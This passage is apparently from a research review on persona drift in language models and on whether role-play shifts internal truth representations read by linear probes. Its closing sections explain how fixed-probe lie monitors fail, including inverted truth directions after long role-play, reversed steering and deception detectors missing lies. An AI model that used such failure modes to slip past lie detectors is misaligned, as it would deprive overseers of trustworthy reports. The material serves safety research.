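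The pull of the default is constant in this formula, so it can't by itself explain why a character fades over time. It explains what the model returns to once something else has weakened the character. Attention decay explains why the instructions lose influence but not what replaces them, so the two causes may work together. Imitation is different because the model may shift toward its partner's character instead of the default.

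Several observations help to separate them:

| Observation | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Characters fade towards the default model when the user's messages are fixed | The default exerts a pull without a partner's character to imitate |
| Practical requests speed up fading at the same length | The content of the conversation matters as well as its length |
| A model begins to follow its partner's unseen instruction | It imitates the partner, since its default would not favour that instruction |
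| A repeated description helps, but a specific instruction helps more | Distance matters, but so does applying the description |
| New speaker labels stop echoing but only slightly reduce persona drift | Confusion about speakers contributes more to echoing than to fading |

The evidence that attention decay is a cause is the weakest of the three, because no experiment here raised attention back to its early level late in a conversation while keeping everything else the same. If doing so restored the character, that would be much stronger evidence than the decline in attention alone.

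When a model playing a customer starts to echo a polite seller, it could be imitating the seller or returning to its default Assistant character, because the two are similar. A better test would have the same model play both a polite seller and a rude customer. If imitation dominates, the seller should become ruder, and if the default dominates, the customer should become more polite.

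## Does a model come to hold true what its character says?

While playing a character, a model may assert things that it would deny as the Assistant. Llama 3.3 70B answers yes when asked whether the Earth travels around the Sun, but answers no when playing a Ptolemaic astronomer. The model might still represent the astronomer's answer as false internally and give it anyway, as an actor would, or playing the astronomer might change that representation. The output is the same either way, so researchers look for the difference in the model's activations. They often call such representations "beliefs", as shorthand for what a probe can read and how the model acts on it.

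### Finding a truth direction

Researchers can find a truth direction the same way they find a persona or refusal direction, by subtracting a model's average activation on simple false statements from its average on true ones. A linear probe trained to separate the two groups gives a similar direction. Projecting a new activation onto this direction gives a truth score.

The direction should also work on new topics and not depend on something that merely accompanies truth, such as how common a belief is. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested how the preceding text affects these scores in Llama 2 and OLMo models. A sentence's score changed when an earlier sentence supported or contradicted it, as it should, but it often changed after irrelevant sentences too. Moving a premise along the direction also shifted the conclusion's score, so the models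 seem to use the direction to some extent when drawing inferences.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that a direction in a model's activations can appear to represent truth but represent something else. They gave Gemma 3 27B questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, placed "Yes" and then "No" in the assistant's turn, and recorded the activation at each answer. A probe separated correct from incorrect answers well. Then they told the model that it was opposite day and showed it two questions with wrong answers. On new questions, the probe now scored incorrect answers higher than correct ones.

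The probe had apparently learned which answer the model was expected to give, which is normally the true one. The researchers therefore trained the probes for their main experiments on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so that correct answers had to score higher than incorrect ones in both.

### Conversations that reverse the direction

Lampinen and colleagues replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. One was about the model's consciousness. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. To measure how well the probe still separated answers, they computed

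margin = Σ (score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer)

The sum runs over all the questions in a set. For example, if "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2 on the question about sound, that question adds 5 to the margin. If "No" scored −1 and "Yes" scored 2, it would add −3, and the probe would be ranking the wrong answer higher.

The margin stayed roughly the same for general facts throughout both conversations but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. Gemma's share of correct answers changed in a similar way.

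| Questions | No earlier text | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not tested | 0% |

The chakra result is the clearer of the two, because people dispute the correct answers to some questions about a model's consciousness. A conversation that Gemma itself took part in had a similar effect to the replayed one, so the reversal doesn't depend on another model's writing.

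The reversal can also be undone quickly. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. At the end of the chakra conversation, the researchers added an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies, and the margin moved substantially back towards the correct answers but did not become positive again. Lampinen and colleagues interpret these changes as role-play rather than a change in what the model knows or believes. That is reasonable, given that the margin can reverse from one message to the next.

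Stories had much less effect than role-play. The margin barely changed after the model wrote a science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, and changed only somewhat after a story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name. Role-play had the larger effect, even though it otherwise keeps more of the Assistant's features than a story does, because the character is still speaking when the next question comes. After a story, the Assistant answers that question as itself.

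The study covers only a few conversations, and the effect depends on the model. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion one. In Qwen3 14B, only the opposite-day result replicated, because that model answered the consciousness questions at close to chance even without a conversation.

### Fifteen historical characters

Sturgeon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B take on characters whose beliefs are well documented. Ten were real people, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. To check that the model had adopted a character, the researchers asked it for details such as its name, birthplace and era. A second model judged the answers, and also rated from 0 to 100 how far answers to open questions reflected the character's worldview.

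| How the model received the character | Answers that adopted the identity | Worldview rating |
|---|---|---|
| A detailed system prompt | 100% | 59.0 |
| Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character, plus a system prompt | 98.4% | 86.8 |
| 32 first-person facts in the prompt, without a name | 50.4% | 30.4 |

The average for the facts covers a wide range, from some obscure characters that the model never adopted to the more famous ones, which it adopted 80% to 100% of the time.

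For each character, the researchers wrote 120 falsehoods that the person would have believed, such as Darwin's view that light travels through an invisible aether, and 120 on similar topics that the person would have rejected. They scored all of them with a truth probe before and after introducing the character, then computed the protection gap:

protection gap = change in score for believed falsehoods − change in score for rejected falsehoods

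Suppose a character lowers the average score of believed falsehoods from −1.0 to −1.5 and the average score of rejected falsehoods from −1.0 to −2.4. The gap between the two changes is −0.5 − (−1.4), or 0.9. So the gap can be positive even if the model doesn't mark anything as more true than before.

The gap was positive for every character, at 0.86 with the system prompt, 0.93 with fine-tuning and 0.46 with the facts. But on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, fine-tuning raised false statements accepted in the character's time by only 0.05, to 0.43. Statements that were both true and accepted at the time scored 0.86. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that the truth representation hardly shifts even when the model adopts a character almost completely.

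Its behaviour fits this. When the researchers had the fine-tuned model assert a believed falsehood and then told it that many experts disagreed, it stood by the claim 14.2% of the time, compared with 64.9% for true claims. It often withdrew the falsehood while still speaking as the character.

Other kinds of training had a larger effect. Open Character Training, which uses a written description of the character's worldview and the character's own reflections, raised the believed falsehoods by 0.124, and the model defended them 62.3% of the time. Training on bad medical advice, which produced emergent misalignment, caused the largest shift. It raised harmful falsehoods about history by 0.28, although only 6% of that model's replies to open questions were misaligned. These results make the small change under ordinary role-play more convincing, because they show that the method can detect a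 shift.

### Do the two studies conflict?

One study found that role-play can reverse the marks of truth, and the other found that it barely changes them. The studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflicting results.

| | Lampinen and colleagues | Sturgeon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | Claims tied to the conversation, and general facts | Beliefs of the character's era |
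| Source of the character | Earlier replies in the conversation | A description, biographical facts or fine-tuning |
| Earlier text | Conversations of several turns | A system prompt or up to 32 short exchanges |
| Where the probe reads | At "Yes" or "No" in the assistant's turn | At the end of a statement in the user's turn |
| Probe's training data | Answers in chats, including opposite day | Plain statements outside a chat |

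The first two rows probably matter most. By the end of the chakra conversation, the model appeared to have made many claims about chakras. A prompt describing Darwin doesn't contain any claim about the aether, so a statement about the aether is closer to the general facts, whose marks also stayed stable in the conversations. The results are compatible if the marks of a character's claims change only after the character has made those claims or closely related ones.

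Other research makes this plausible. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that relevant context generally changed how models represented a statement's truth more than random context did. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) cites work by Sarkar and colleagues in which one model's assertion during a joint task shifted another model's representation of whether a proposition was true. If language models use earlier replies as evidence of who is speaking, a reply in which the character makes the claim should also be stronger evidence than a biography that never mentions it.

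Length is a less likely explanation, because the margin began to swing after a few turns of the scripted argument, while 32 exchanges of biographical facts had little effect.

Where the probe reads might matter, because a statement in the user's turn is the user's claim, and the character doesn't have to share it. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues object that a model might never make such statements itself. But Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results did not change significantly when they put the statements in the assistant's turn, so the choice of turn alone probably does not explain the disagreement.

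### How much depends on the probe?

von Klinski and colleagues avoided the problem by using answers that models had written themselves. They created 15 characters who reject basic facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Three models answered about 100 questions for each character, once in character and once as the Assistant. At first, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed just by detecting the prompt. The researchers then placed both answers after the character's prompt. The table shows the AUC of some of the probes in Llama 3.3 70B, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

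| Probe's training data | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Statements under honest and dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Chat replies, some under instructions to answer falsely | 0.98 | 0.98 |

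The last row gives the result of the probe that von Klinski and colleagues designed. It means that, at least in a single exchange, the model's activations still differ clearly between true and false answers while the prompt assigns a character who denies the facts. This supports the conclusion about historical characters.

The first row is less reassuring because Sturgeon and colleagues also trained their probe on plain statements and used it on the same model. When they tested the probe in a chat format, it worked at layer 56, with an AUC of 0.92, but fell to chance at layers 24 to 30. Their main results come from layer 56 and so remain credible, but some supporting results come from layer 30 and are harder to trust. The choice of layer may also explain the poor score in the first row.

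A probe that detects obedience to instructions can't easily explain the reversal in Gemma, because the opposite-day examples guard against this much as the instructions to answer falsely do. The probe could still have learned something else that usually accompanies truth, such as agreement with the model's earlier replies. Tran found signs of this in Qwen2.5-7B, using a probe trained on first answers to trivia questions and then left unchanged. When the model repeated a wrong answer, the probe's truth score rose for 79 of 80 questions. But in four other models, the pattern did not hold on questions outside the probe's training data.

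### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would use the same model, statements and probes in both settings. The model could play the Ptolemaic astronomer, for example, and researchers could measure how it marks the claim that the Sun circles the Earth after four kinds of text:

- only a prompt describing the astronomer
- the prompt and a long conversation about something else
- the prompt and an equally long conversation in which the astronomer makes the claim
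- the same conversation, except that the user makes the claim and the astronomer never takes a position

The reversal should appear only in the third case if the character's own assertion causes it, but also in the second and fourth if length does. If different probes give different results on the same activations, much of the conflict comes from the probes. Reading each claim in both the user's and the assistant's turn would test the remaining difference.

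A reversal would not show whether the model had lost the distinction or only represented it differently. Researchers could test this by training a new probe at the end of the conversation on some of the astronomer's claims and testing it on others, using equal numbers of true and false claims. If the new probe separated the true claims from the false ones, the information would still be there in another form. The best probe that von Klinski and colleagues tested is an obvious choice for the whole experiment, because they used it only on single exchanges and name longer conversations as the next step.

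### Opinions and actions after long contexts

A model's stated views can also shift when nobody assigns it a character. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions before and after a long debate or reading. The models either spent ten rounds debating moral dilemmas and whether to answer risky requests, or read political texts of up to 80,000 words. The researchers also tested the models' actions by giving them a task in which their choice of tool implied a position. The table shows how often the positions changed.

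| Model | Stated, after debate | In action, after debate | Stated, after reading | In action, after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| Grok 4 | Not tested | Not tested | 27.2% | 23.3% |

When one model tried to persuade another, the other's stated positions changed mostly in the early rounds, while its actions kept changing over more rounds. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 72.7% of cases when its partner relied on factual information, more often than after an open debate.

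In a smaller test with conservative texts, Geng and colleagues masked between 10 and 200 of the sentences most relevant to a question, and Grok 4 still changed its position in 83% to 90% of cases after reading the rest. They conclude that the overall framing of the texts matters more than specific information about the topic. This would fit a model that infers from a long text what kind of speaker it should be, but they did not test that explanation.

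Geng and colleagues did not examine activations, so their results can't show whether any internal marks changed. Most of their questions also have no factual answer for a truth probe to detect. But the study does show that accumulated text can change what a model does as well as what it says, and a developer may care about this whether or not the model "believes" its new position.

### Monitors built on fixed probes

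Some safety researchers hope to use truth probes to detect lies while a model is in use. Developers would train a probe once, set a threshold and flag any reply that scored below it. This plan becomes unreliable if the direction the probe reads inverts during a conversation. With a threshold of 0, the probe would flag a false claim about chakras that scored −2 in a new chat, but would miss the same claim if it scored 2 after a long role-play conversation. It might also flag the correct answer.

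A developer would not catch this problem by testing the probe mid-conversation with facts whose answers are known, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum. In the conversations that Lampinen and colleagues replayed, the probe's readings for such facts stayed stable, so the probe would have passed the test while misreading the claims under discussion.

Interventions can go wrong in the same way. The researchers steered Gemma along a direction that made it more likely to answer "yes" to the chakra questions in a new chat. After the chakra conversation, the same steering made it more likely to answer "no". But with the consciousness questions, steering had similar effects before and after the conversation, so an intervention that works in one long conversation may fail in another.

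Fixed probes can fail in short exchanges too. In one test by von Klinski and colleagues, the correct answer to a sum broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. Eight of the nine earlier probes ranked the wrong answers higher. Their own probe ranked every pair correctly, but they had designed its training data to prevent this mistake. In Gemma 4, one earlier probe scored almost perfectly on this test and two similar ones, but its AUC was only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt. Other confounds therefore remain to be found.

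Building a detector from characters does not solve the problem either. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) derived a direction by comparing a model's activations when it played deceptive characters with those when it played honest ones. This direction often ranked lies above honest answers more reliably than probes trained on a single dataset did. But when a model falsely denied knowing something, the direction responded mainly to the words of the denial, which an honest reply can also contain. With thresholds that flagged 1% of honest answers, none of the six detectors they compared caught at least half of the lies in any of four models.

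*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that models have both a general truth direction and others specific to particular domains, which could explain this mixed record. A probe could then work across many subjects and still fail badly on some. Training the probe on more varied examples should help, especially if they come from late in long conversations and include claims the model has already made in character.
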